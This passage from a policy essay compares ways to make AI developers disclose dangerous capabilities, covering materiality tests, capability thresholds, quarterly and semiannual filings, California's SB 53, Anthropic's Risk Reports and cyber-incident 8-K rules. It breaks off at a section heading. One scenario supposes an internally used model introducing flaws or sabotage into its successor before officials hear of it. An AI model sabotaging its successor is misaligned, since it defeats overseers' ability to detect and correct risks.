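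The SEC's leaders also prefer to rely on financial materiality, but they don't want new items for AI. In December 2025, the agency's Investor Advisory Committee drafted a proposal that companies define what they mean by AI and report how they use it and how their boards oversee it. Chairman Paul Atkins rebuffed the idea, saying that existing rules already require companies to report such matters if they are material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Three months later, he warned that disclosure "swiftly loses its discipline" if each new technology becomes a pretext for new items (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, 2026). The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) also proposes to withdraw the agency's 2024 climate rules, which Strauss and colleagues cite as evidence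 that SEC forms can cover a new kind of risk.

### Why a capability threshold can act sooner

A capability threshold ties the duty to report to what the model can do. In the invented case, the law might require a report whenever untrained people succeed at the biological task at least twice as often with the model as without it. The duty would arise as soon as the trial results came in, before anyone had suffered harm or paid for access. This early timing is the main argument for thresholds, because with a danger this large, the first economic effect investors notice might be the disaster itself.

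Some evidence suggests that companies tend to leave out such dangers when they choose what to discuss. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a language model and human reviewers to search 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Only 4 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI systems might acquire dangerous capabilities, although a panel of 272 experts had placed this risk among the five most severe. Across all 24 risks, the researchers found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 mentioned discrimination and only 2 mentioned misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values.

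The study covers only companies that had gone public by December 2025, so it leaves out several leading developers. A company can also manage a risk without writing about it. Still, the results give little reason to expect that companies will voluntarily disclose the findings that capability thresholds are meant to identify.

### The largest companies can leave out the most

Investors judge a fact against everything else they know about a company, so the same fact matters less in a bigger one. Georgiev (2017) argues in *Too Big to Disclose* that the largest companies can therefore lawfully omit matters that are huge in absolute terms. In 2011, Microsoft agreed to buy Skype for $8.5 billion, its largest deal until then and equal to 7.8% of its total assets. It announced the purchase in a press release but filed neither the agreement nor a summary of the key terms, presumably because it considered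 the agreement immaterial. Over ten years, Microsoft bought 76 private companies and filed none of the agreements.

Berkshire Hathaway makes a better test case because its railway subsidiary, BNSF, also files reports. SEC rules let a company omit damages claims worth less than 10% of its assets, a threshold Georgiev puts at $55.2 billion for Berkshire in 2015. Berkshire's annual reports disclosed no individual lawsuits in five years, while BNSF described an antitrust class action over the same period. In 2015 BNSF also estimated its losses from asbestos and injury claims at $330 million to $445 million. Georgiev assumes that both Microsoft and Berkshire followed the rules and blames the materiality standard for the gaps.

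The same problem could arise with AI developers that belong to larger groups. SpaceX's investors would weigh a finding at xAI against the value of the whole company, including its rockets and satellites. Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had described in earlier SEC filings. Amazon had disclosed the relevant kind of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72. The researchers suggest company size as one explanation.

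However, materiality doesn't depend on size alone. Georgiev describes a case about the investment firm Blackstone in which an appeals court held that an error too small to matter to the whole firm can still be material if it concerns a particularly important part of the business. By this reasoning, a company that sells little except AI models could hardly treat a finding about its newest model as unimportant. The reasoning is less helpful for a conglomerate, where AI may be one business among many.

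Georgiev proposes adding fixed dollar amounts to the materiality test in some areas and updating them periodically. A capability threshold would also not depend on the company's size, which is an advantage because a model doesn't become less dangerous when its owner grows.

### Harm that never reaches the share price

Defenders of the investor test reply that harm to outsiders usually comes back to the company through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue, at which point investors care about it. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this for AI by examining 1,901 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm, along with the SEC filings of the companies that had provided or used those systems. For half of the incidents, the companies did not mention that kind of risk in their filings either before or after the incident.

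The companies disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms. These include disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned no such risk in its annual reports before or after. The gap also appears within individual companies, so differences between companies don't fully explain it.

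The matching was lenient, because a general sentence about a kind of risk counted as disclosure. But the researchers could not observe what the incidents cost, so some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive for the companies and others may have cost them nothing.

Governments can make it expensive for companies to harm outsiders. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. Disclosure of such harm can also improve. Among incidents of discrimination and toxic content that harmed whole groups, the share involving a kind of risk that never appeared in filings fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. The researchers can't say which law or event caused the change.

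Fines can't solve the problem for catastrophes, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose the disaster in the invented case would cause $10 trillion of damage, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The expected losses are:

- **Everyone else:** 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion
- **Shareholders:** at most 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

The public's expected loss is 20 times the shareholders', and no fine could make the shareholders' loss match it, since the disaster would already have bankrupted the company. An investor with shares across the whole market would also lose money on other holdings, but the legal test is what matters to a decision about this company's shares.

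### When everything becomes material

A test that counts the whole $10 trillion has the opposite problem. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the disaster represents $1 billion of expected harm, and even a 1 in a million chance represents $10 million. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so a cautious developer might report almost every improvement in its models' knowledge of biology. Trivial reports would then overwhelm officials.

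A test based on probability and magnitude would make at least three-quarters of the list material if it relied on expert opinion. In the survey that Saeri and colleagues used, experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

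One reply is that the test should count only the change in risk that a finding reveals. A model that is slightly better at biology than last month's public models barely alters the total risk, even if the total is large. This would remove many trivial reports, but developers would still have to estimate very small changes in probability.

Georgiev quotes a 1989 release in which the SEC called the probability-and-magnitude test "inapposite" to Item 303, its rule on known trends and uncertainties. The agency asked instead whether a trend was "reasonably likely" to have a material effect. A similar minimum likelihood for AI disclosures would keep out far-fetched scenarios, but it would also exclude a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, which officials would want to hear about.

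Setting a minimum for the evidence might work better. In the Matrixx case, the Supreme Court required "something more" than the mere existence of complaints about a medicine. A similar rule for AI could require a report when a controlled trial shows that a model gives real help, but not when an engineer merely suspects it. The developer and the official would not need to agree on the probability of a disaster.

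### A flexible standard or a fixed line

Because the materiality standard is uncertain, companies have invented shortcuts. Besides the 5% rule, Georgiev mentions a "five-minute rule", under which a matter is material if the board needs more than five minutes to discuss it. Fixed thresholds are more predictable, but only if different testers get similar results. Testers can check whether volunteers succeed twice as often with a model as without it, but whether the model gives "meaningful help to a novice" is about as open to argument as whether a fact is material. California also lets each large developer define its own thresholds, so companies may know their own thresholds while outsiders struggle to compare them.

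*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes the same trade-off in AI regulation generally. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they become outdated more quickly and encourage box-ticking.

Companies can game both approaches. A developer could stay below a threshold by recruiting less capable volunteers or ending the trial early, much as some companies once kept deliberate accounting errors just under 5%. Under a materiality standard, the easier method is to write something vague. Allmendinger and colleagues studied how companies updated their disclosures after an incident involving a type of risk they had already disclosed. In 45% of cases the relevant passage stayed the same, and in another 44% the company changed the wording without adding anything about the risk. The shareholder advocacy group As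 You Sow complains that if companies define materiality for themselves, investors can't easily compare their reports, according to Governance Intelligence's *SEC's proposed Regulation S-K reform ignores growing material risks*. Gaming a threshold is probably easier to detect than vague disclosure, if an outside evaluator can repeat the test.

Thresholds become outdated. If every new model crosses one, officials learn nothing when a model crosses it, and a threshold for biology will not catch a danger nobody had foreseen when the law was written. The materiality standard has not needed such updating since 1976. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards specific rules as regulators learn more. They base this partly on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and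 they accept that more rules may be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. Their advice covers all kinds of safety measures, but reporting a test result is simpler than making a model safe, so disclosure may be ready for fixed rules sooner.

The two approaches also give competitors different information. Competitors can learn what is now possible from a public report that a model has crossed a known threshold, and if the company reports nothing, they may infer that it hasn't reached the threshold. A materiality filing is usually less precise, but competitors can learn from it that managers expect the result to affect the company's value. A developer could keep most of this from competitors by sending a threshold report to an official in confidence. It can't do that under the investor test, because the information has to reach the whole market.

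Georgiev would keep the materiality standard and use fixed amounts as a safety net. For AI capabilities, it may make more sense to start with thresholds for the dangers that developers already know how to test for. The materiality standard could then be the safety net, requiring developers to report anything else that a reasonable safety official would consider important.

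## Reports on a fixed schedule

A disclosure law has to specify when a company reports, as well as which facts matter. Under securities law, a company files current reports within days of certain events and periodic reports on fixed dates whether or not anything has happened.

Urgent news should go into a current report, but that depends on somebody inside the company noticing the event and deciding that it counts. A periodic report requires the company's lawyers and accountants to go down the same list of headings every quarter and ask what has changed, even if nobody has noticed anything unusual. Because the headings stay the same, readers can also compare this spring with last spring, or one company with another.

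A fixed deadline also makes a missing report easy to notice. If a company files no current report for six months, outsiders can't tell whether nothing has happened or whether managers are withholding something. But outsiders soon know when a company misses a quarterly report, and the company must explain the delay in a public notice, Form 12b-25, within one business day of the deadline.

### What goes into a 10-K and a 10-Q

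The annual Form 10-K starts by describing the business and its risk factors, the dangers that could hurt the company or its shares. It also covers cybersecurity, property and lawsuits. In a section called management's discussion and analysis, managers explain why results changed from the year before. The audited accounts follow, then information on the directors and on executive pay. The largest companies must file within 60 days of the end of their financial year, and the smallest within 90.

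The quarterly Form 10-Q requires less than the annual report. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to make quarterly reports optional, lists what companies must now report, including the quarter's accounts, management's discussion of them, lawsuits, defaults, changes in financial controls and material changes in risk factors. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report. An outside accountant reviews the accounts for anything that needs correcting but does not audit them, and so gives no opinion on whether they are fair as a whole.

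Larger companies must file a 10-Q within 40 days after the end of the quarter, and the rest within 45. A company counts as larger only after a year of reporting, so even SpaceX and Anthropic start with the 45-day deadline.

A company sets out its risks in full in its annual 10-K, and each quarterly 10-Q then has to mention only material changes. Suppose an AI developer's 10-K warns that criminals might use its models for cyberattacks, and in May its testers find that a new model can break into corporate networks unaided. If that is material to investors, the next 10-Q has to update the warning, and readers can compare the two filings to see what changed and roughly when. But a company can write "no material changes" every quarter with little thought, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone checked.

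### Half-yearly, then quarterly

The SEC has changed the required reporting interval several times. It has required annual reports since 1935. In 1946 it told some companies to report their sales every quarter, but it dropped that requirement in 1953. Two years later it introduced a half-yearly report, Form 9-K, which contained a few lines from the income statement and no detailed balance sheet. The quarterly 10-Q replaced it in 1970.

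In 1969, a review led by SEC Commissioner Francis Wheat recommended quarterly reports, on the grounds that a regular report would be more useful than the event-driven "irregular 8-K report". The SEC at first proposed to abolish both the 8-K and the 9-K, but it kept the 8-K. It wanted the quarterly 10-Q to back up the news that companies were already releasing with detailed information in a uniform format.

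The European Union and the United Kingdom dropped mandatory quarterly reports in the 2010s, and Japan enacted the same change in 2024.

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting American companies report every six months instead of every quarter. According to Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, a company would tick a box on the cover of its 10-K and then file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three 10-Qs. It could not switch back until its next 10-K. The 10-S would have the same contents and deadlines as a 10-Q but cover six months.

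Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, argued that rigid rules had kept companies and their investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them, and that flexibility would encourage companies to go public and stay public. The SEC also expects companies to save money and managers' time. On an investment industry group's website, Alquist and Lewis (2026), in *Economic Analysis of the SEC’s Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting*, estimated annual benefits of about $394 million, against about $159 million in costs. These figures cover only effects the economists could express in dollars, and the value of timely information to investors is hard to price.

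The public response was hostile. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, classified the comment letters. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that by July 9, three days after the comment period closed, roughly 97% of 11,997 letters opposed the change, and nearly 60,000 people had sent form letters against it. A month later, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*, Zach had counted more than 170,000 original letters, 99.5% of them opposed. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the Keep It Quarterly campaign, calls the response the largest in the agency's history.

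Comment letters show how strongly people feel, but they aren't a representative sample of investors, especially when a campaign has urged people to write. Surveys found a more even split, mostly between the people who use the reports and the companies that pay for them. Of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers with the CFA charter, a professional investment qualification, 62% opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. In 2019, 75% of 183 listed companies told the Nasdaq exchange that they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reports.

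Some critics would rather shorten the 10-Q than have companies file it less often. The Investment Adviser Association recommended shortening it, and SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce raised the idea.

The SEC had not adopted the rule by late November 2026. On November 24, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described it as a proposal that, in the view of a group of Wharton professors, overstates the benefits of half-yearly reports and understates the harms.

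### Whether frequent reports make managers short-sighted

Much of the argument over reporting frequency is about short-termism, which means sacrificing a company's future to improve its next results. Managers might put off maintenance or cut research. *How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2014) showed mathematically how this could happen even if investors are perfectly rational. The argument depends on investors seeing a company's results but not which projects its managers have chosen.

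A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. A manager can choose a slow project worth $110 million on average or a quick one worth $100 million. The slow project has a one-in-three chance of strong results in the first quarter, and the quick one has a two-in-three chance. Investors assume that the manager has chosen the slow project. They value it at $130 million if the first results are strong and $100 million if they are weak, which averages out correctly:

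(1/3 × 130) + (2/3 × 100) = $110 million.

If the manager secretly picks the quick project, strong early results become more likely and the average valuation after the first report rises:

(2/3 × 130) + (1/3 × 100) = $120 million.

A manager who cares mainly about the share price in three months will pick the quick project, although it is worth $10 million less. Investors eventually realize this and value the company at $100 million, so the shareholders lose. Without a first-quarter report, investors would initially value the company at $110 million whichever project the manager chose, so the manager would gain nothing by picking the worse one.

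Gigler and colleagues also found that frequent reports help by making it harder for managers to get away with projects that lose money. Either effect can be larger, so we can't tell from the theory alone how often companies should report.

Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied how reporting frequency affected investment, using American data from 1950 to 1970, when companies were moving from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Companies switched at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in investment at companies that had switched with changes at similar companies that had not. Annual investment in fixed assets fell by roughly 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets after a switch.

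This large drop in investment could mean that frequent reports made managers short-sighted, or that they stopped managers from wasting money. Kraft and colleagues thought short-sightedness fitted better, partly because efficiency and sales growth also declined afterwards. However, some of the companies had chosen when to start reporting more often, and whatever prompted that choice might have affected their investment.

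Britain offers a more recent test, because it required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, compared companies that the rule forced to report more often with companies that already reported quarterly. They found no significant effect on investment, but more companies began publishing earnings or sales forecasts, and analyst coverage increased. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports. Those that stopped did not invest noticeably more than the others, and fewer analysts covered them.

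The British rule was weaker than the American one, since companies could satisfy it with a short description instead of full accounts. A requirement that light may not put much pressure on managers. But the results suggest that going back to half-yearly reports would do little for investment, and that most companies keep publishing something once investors expect it. Cohen and colleagues predict the same in America, at least at first, with many companies issuing quarterly earnings releases instead of full 10-Qs. The CFA charterholders are less confident, and only 32% of them expect companies to keep filing quarterly reports voluntarily.

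For AI, the nearest equivalent of cutting research to meet a quarterly target is rushing tests to meet a reporting date. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for comprehensive model evaluations at least every three months. The company lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter one had led teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic has an interest in justifying the relaxation of its own commitment, but its explanation is plausible because a controlled trial with human volunteers can easily take more than three months to design, run and analyze.

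### The quarterly reports that AI developers owe

The federal government came close to requiring quarterly AI reports before any state did. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed that companies notify it every quarter if they were conducting training runs above 10^26 operations or building or acquiring very large computing clusters, or planned to do so in the next six months. The bureau would then send them questions about matters such as the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies would have 30 days to answer.

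Unlike a 10-Q, this proposal would have required companies to report their plans, so officials could have learned of a training run before it started. It also dealt well with gaps in reporting, because a company that had reported an activity would have had to file a confirmation in any of the next seven quarters in which it had nothing further to report.

The proposal relied on an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

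Under California's SB 53, now the main American requirement, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing, so a developer can choose a longer interval if it can defend it as reasonable. Because the duty covers only assessments, a developer that has assessed nothing new in three months may have nothing to summarize. The developer's published framework must explain how it assesses risks from internal use, which narrows this loophole but doesn't close it. New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

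Under the July 2026 version of its voluntary policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly available models, as well as internal models whose misaligned behavior or automation of research could pose much greater risks than earlier models did. The 30-day allowance is new, and Anthropic says it will make thorough reports easier to produce because staff won't have to add very recent changes at short notice. Public companies similarly get 40 or 45 days to prepare a 10-Q.

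Charnock and colleagues compare two ways to report on models that developers use for their own research and engineering. One is to add a section to the system card that accompanies each new model. This is convenient but could miss uses unrelated to the new model, such as running experiments or evaluating other models. It also depends on the developer continuing to publish system cards. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report on a regular schedule, because the risks from internal use continue between releases. They propose a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

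The longest possible wait between an event and the report that covers it differs by schedule, as the table shows. The table assumes that the event happens just after one report's cut-off date, and that the next report covers it and comes out on the last permitted day.

| Report | Interval | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Form 10-Q | Three months, plus 40 or 45 days to file | About four and a half months |
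| Proposed Form 10-S | Six months, plus 40 or 45 days to file | About seven and a half months |
| California summary | Three months by default | About three months, if the developer has assessed the risk |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Three to six months, with a cut-off up to 30 days before publication | About seven months |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | 90 days or a significant change | 90 days at most |

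Anthropic's seven-month period applies only to ordinary cases. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds above than any model it has publicly analyzed. It must also publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

### Whether three months is soon enough

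Suppose a developer sends California its summary on March 31. On April 5 its engineers start using a new model to write training code and generate data for its successor. The successor finishes training on June 20, and the next summary is due on June 30. By the time officials learn about the first model, it has already shaped the successor and may have introduced flaws or sabotage into it.

The SEC also suggests in its proposal that half-yearly accounts might suit a drug company with no sales, because its investors care mainly about product development and regulatory approvals. An AI developer is similar because a new model may matter more than another quarter's revenue. But a clinical trial has a recognizable end, and a regulator decides on the drug. Charnock and colleagues note that internal AI systems can change continuously through further training and redeployment, so there may be no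 natural moment to report. This is a reason to keep fixed reporting dates, even if three months is sometimes too long to wait.

Reporting every month would shorten the wait but worsen the problem that Anthropic described. A better fix is to make most reports short. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues (2026) under which a developer would update its report when something invalidates its safety case, which is its published argument that a model is safe enough to use. The length of each report would depend on how much the model's capabilities or risks had grown. If little had changed, a quarterly report could mostly confirm the earlier argument. A 10-Q updates the risk factors in a 10-K in a similar way, and both have the same weakness, since developers could confirm old arguments without checking them. Charnock and colleagues would at least require developers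 to report new uses in sensitive work, even if the developers think the existing safety case covers those uses.

Frequent changes to the tests and definitions also make it hard to compare reporting periods. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Two of the revisions changed how it defines the threshold for automated research, and another changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could therefore assess a model against different thresholds in two consecutive Risk Reports.

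Tests may also need replacing as models improve. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting scores on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, but they acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high for either to be informative. When a company changes an accounting method, it normally recalculates earlier years' results under the new method. A developer that replaces a test could similarly run the new one on its previous model, so that readers can still see how much has changed.

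California's emergency office has no power to intervene, so a summary that arrives three months late may do little harm beyond delaying its questions. An agency that could halt internal use would need to know about a model before engineers started using it. The 2024 federal proposal, which covered the next six months, would have suited such an agency better than any of the reports now required.

### Working around the date

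The due date of a periodic report is known in advance, so a company can arrange to look better on that date than it usually does. Anton Valukas, the examiner in the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, found that the bank had used short-term deals called Repo 105 to take around $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of each of the first two quarters of that year. It took the assets back days later, so its published balance sheets showed less debt than it usually had.

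An AI developer could do something similar by starting to use a risky model just after the cut-off date, or by withdrawing it briefly just before. Under California's law, it could also delay finishing an assessment until the current summary had gone out. Anthropic's 30-day deadline starts when the company determines that an internal model poses greater risks, so a slow decision would postpone the report. A busy team might put off a difficult judgment even without acting in bad faith.

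Some of these games are easy to prevent. Reports can cover the whole period since the last one instead of a single day. Anthropic's policy partly does this. Each Risk Report must review decisions made between reports to start using risky models internally, and must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose what share of their internal computing for running models goes to the models doing sensitive work, averaged over the month before publication. A developer that wanted a low figure could move work out of that month. An average over the full quarter, together with the highest weekly figure, would be harder to manipulate. A deadline for analyzing a new internal model could run from the day staff first use it, which the company's logs would record.

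Reports tied to significant changes avoid the problem of known dates, but the developer has to decide what counts as significant. Charnock and colleagues accept that this relies on developers to monitor themselves, and that frequent changes could tempt them to rush their reports. Release-linked reports give developers even more control, because a company can avoid publishing a system card for its strongest model by not releasing it. With the 90-day limit, a developer would have to report even if it decided nothing significant had happened. If it had been using a new model for two months, it would have to either disclose that or leave it out of a report that was supposed to cover it.

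## Reports triggered by events

News of a bankruptcy or a serious hack can't wait for the next quarterly report. In the United States, the SEC lists the events that a company must report within days. European and Australian rules instead require listed companies to publish promptly almost anything likely to move their share price. Both approaches work best for events with a clear date. An AI model gains its abilities gradually over months of training, so legislators who want early warning of a dangerous capability have to decide which moment should trigger a report.

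### How Form 8-K works

Form 8-K lists reportable events as numbered items, grouped by subject, such as finances, auditors and changes of leadership. When an event fits one of these items, the company usually has four business days to file. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) explains that day one is the first business day after the event. A company that signs a reportable contract on a Monday must therefore file by Friday, and one that signs on a Saturday must file by the following Thursday. If an event fits no item, the company does not have to file an 8-K, however important the event is, but it can report the event voluntarily under Item 8.01, "other events".

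The four-business-day deadline for Form 8-K dates from 2004. Before that, companies had five business days to report some events and 15 calendar days for others, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Form 8-K*. The SEC first proposed two business days but settled on four after hearing concerns that companies would have to disclose too early and with too little time for analysis, as Cooley reports.

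Some items apply automatically. A company that changes its auditor or loses its chief executive must file whether or not investors would care. Other items, such as the one for new contracts, apply only if the event is material. The automatic items produce some filings of little interest, but outsiders can easily check whether a company has complied. Under the other items, a company that decides an event is immaterial files nothing, and outsiders never learn that it made a decision. The SEC gives companies some protection from fraud claims if they fail to file under certain items that require a quick judgment about materiality.

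A closed list misses whatever its authors did not think of. SEC staff first issued guidance on cyberattacks in 2011, but Form 8-K had no item for them until 2023. It still has none for AI, although Strauss and colleagues have proposed one, and most filings about AI go under the voluntary Item 8.01, as Jia notes in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*

### The cyberattack item

Item 1.05, added in 2023, is the closest model for an AI item because it also covers technical events that a company may not understand at first. A company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material.

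The deadline therefore runs from the date the company decides an incident is material, which may be long after the attack. Suppose a company discovers intruders in its network on Tuesday, September 8, and decides on Friday, September 25 that the incident is material. Its report is due on Thursday, October 1, 23 days after the discovery.

To limit such gaps, the SEC (2023) requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay". It had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but softened the wording after companies complained that they would have to decide with too little information. Its examples of unreasonable delay include a board committee putting off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and a company rewriting its procedures during an attack to give itself more time. If intruders have reached a company's most valuable systems,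 the company may know enough to call the incident material before it knows the full extent of the damage.

The report covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. If the company doesn't yet know the effect, it must say so and file an amendment later. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, such as specific weaknesses in its systems. The SEC originally wanted companies to state also whether the incident was ongoing and whether they had fixed the problem, but dropped this after critics warned that the answers would help attackers.

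Some companies asked the SEC to let them report an attack only after containing it. The SEC replied that investors would meanwhile be trading at the wrong price, and that a report without technical details gives attackers little to use. Others wanted a numerical trigger, such as a percentage of revenue, but a theft of data can badly damage a company's reputation without reaching any financial threshold. The SEC also refused to move the reports into the quarterly 10-Q, because two companies with similar incidents could then report at the same time, even if one had known about its incident for weeks longer.

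The US Attorney General can postpone a report by notifying the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days and a second up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 days, but only for national security. After these 120 days, the SEC would have to grant any further delay. A request alone does not extend the deadline, and Commissioner Peirce (2023), who voted against the rule, thought that getting the Attorney General's approval within four days would be "quite a feat".

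### What companies have filed

Eleven companies filed under Item 1.05 in roughly its first 100 days, according to the law firm Debevoise (2024). The SEC had expected companies to work out the financial impact while deciding whether an incident was material, but many filed before they had done so. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024) notes that in many filings from the first five months, the company said it had not yet decided whether the incident was material. These companies didn't have to report yet, but may have filed anyway so that nobody could accuse them of delay.

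On May 21, 2024, the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for cybersecurity incidents they considered immaterial or were still assessing, and to use Item 8.01 instead. Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, warned that investors might mistake minor incidents for serious ones if companies reported both under the same item. If a company later decides that an incident is material, it has four business days to file again under Item 1.05.

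Companies followed the advice. By February 11, 2025, 26 companies had reported an incident under Item 1.05 since the rule took effect, and 28 had used Item 8.01 since Gerding's statement, according to Debevoise figures in *Cyber Disclosure* (2025). By May 2026, Debevoise counted 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* dates both figures from the 2024 correction, while ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) dates them from the start of the rule in December 2023. If ComplianceHub.Wiki is right, only three more companies reported under the mandatory Item 1.05 in those 15 months.

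Even the higher figure is small for a country with thousands of reporting companies. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings than the growth in cyberattacks would suggest, and little detail in them. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that more recent filings gave investors more information about the affected systems and data. The low count might mean that few attacks were material or that companies were slow to call them material, and the filings alone aren't enough to tell which. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, most incidents that companies reported voluntarily never led to a mandatory report.

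By December 2024, only one company, AT&T, had disclosed asking for the Attorney General's delay, according to the law firm Hunton. Call records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers had been stolen. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June 2024, and AT&T filed in July, about 12 weeks after learning of the theft.

The SEC may rescind Item 1.05. Five banking groups petitioned for this in May 2025, and Chairman Atkins has since opened a broad review of disclosure rules. The banks already report incidents to their regulators in confidence and think this should be enough. They argue that AI-driven hacking tools could monitor SEC filings for vulnerable companies, and that attackers use the threat of a public report as leverage in ransom talks. One ransomware gang reported its own victim to the SEC. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory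 reporting, told American Banker that calling such a filing a roadmap for attackers "is a stretch", since it doesn't have to reveal which weakness they exploited. This is a better reply to the banks' first argument than to their second, because a gang can threaten its victim with publicity even if the report contains no technical details.

The banks' preferred channel has a precedent in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 law that provides for confidential reports to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of discovering an attack and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. The SEC saw no conflict with its own rule, because the government needs information to respond to attacks and investors need it to value shares. The same reasoning would allow rules that require a developer to notify an official quickly and confidentially of a dangerous capability,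 and to report separately to the public if the finding is material to investors.

### Publishing whatever moves the price

The alternative to a list is continuous disclosure. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a company whose shares trade in the EU must publish inside information about itself "as soon as possible". Inside information is precise, not yet public and likely to have a significant effect on the share price. A company may delay publication to protect its legitimate interests if the information does not contradict its latest public statement on the subject and the company can keep it confidential.

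The Australian Securities Exchange similarly requires a company to tell it "immediately" once the company is aware of information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on its share price. Some confidential matters, such as unfinished negotiations, are exempt. A company counts as aware if one of its officers has the information or reasonably ought to have it through their work, so managers can't avoid the duty by arranging not to hear bad news. A company that needs time to prepare an announcement can ask the exchange to halt trading in its shares for up to two days.

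Continuous disclosure covers events that nobody foresaw, which makes it attractive for AI. It would have applied to cyberattacks from the start, without a new reporting item. But companies must judge for themselves whether to disclose each piece of news, and a process that takes months can produce something new to judge every week.

The EU's Court of Justice considered such a process in a 2012 case involving the carmaker Daimler. Its chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, had discussed his possible departure with the chairman in May 2005, but Daimler announced it only in late July, when the board approved it. The shares rose sharply, and investors who had sold earlier sued. The court held that a step towards a decision can itself be inside information. It also held that a future event counts only if there is a realistic prospect of it happening, and that a larger potential effect on the share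 price does not reduce the probability required. American courts weigh probability against magnitude, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster could be material under US law but fail the European test.

Since June 5, 2026, EU companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a "protracted process", only its final event. *EU MAR and UK MAR* (Tricot, Hutter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the intermediate steps can still be inside information. The company must keep them confidential and list the people who know about them, and those people may not trade on them. If the news leaks, the company must publish it as soon as possible. Britain, which inherited the EU rules when it left, has not made the change.

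### When a training run becomes news

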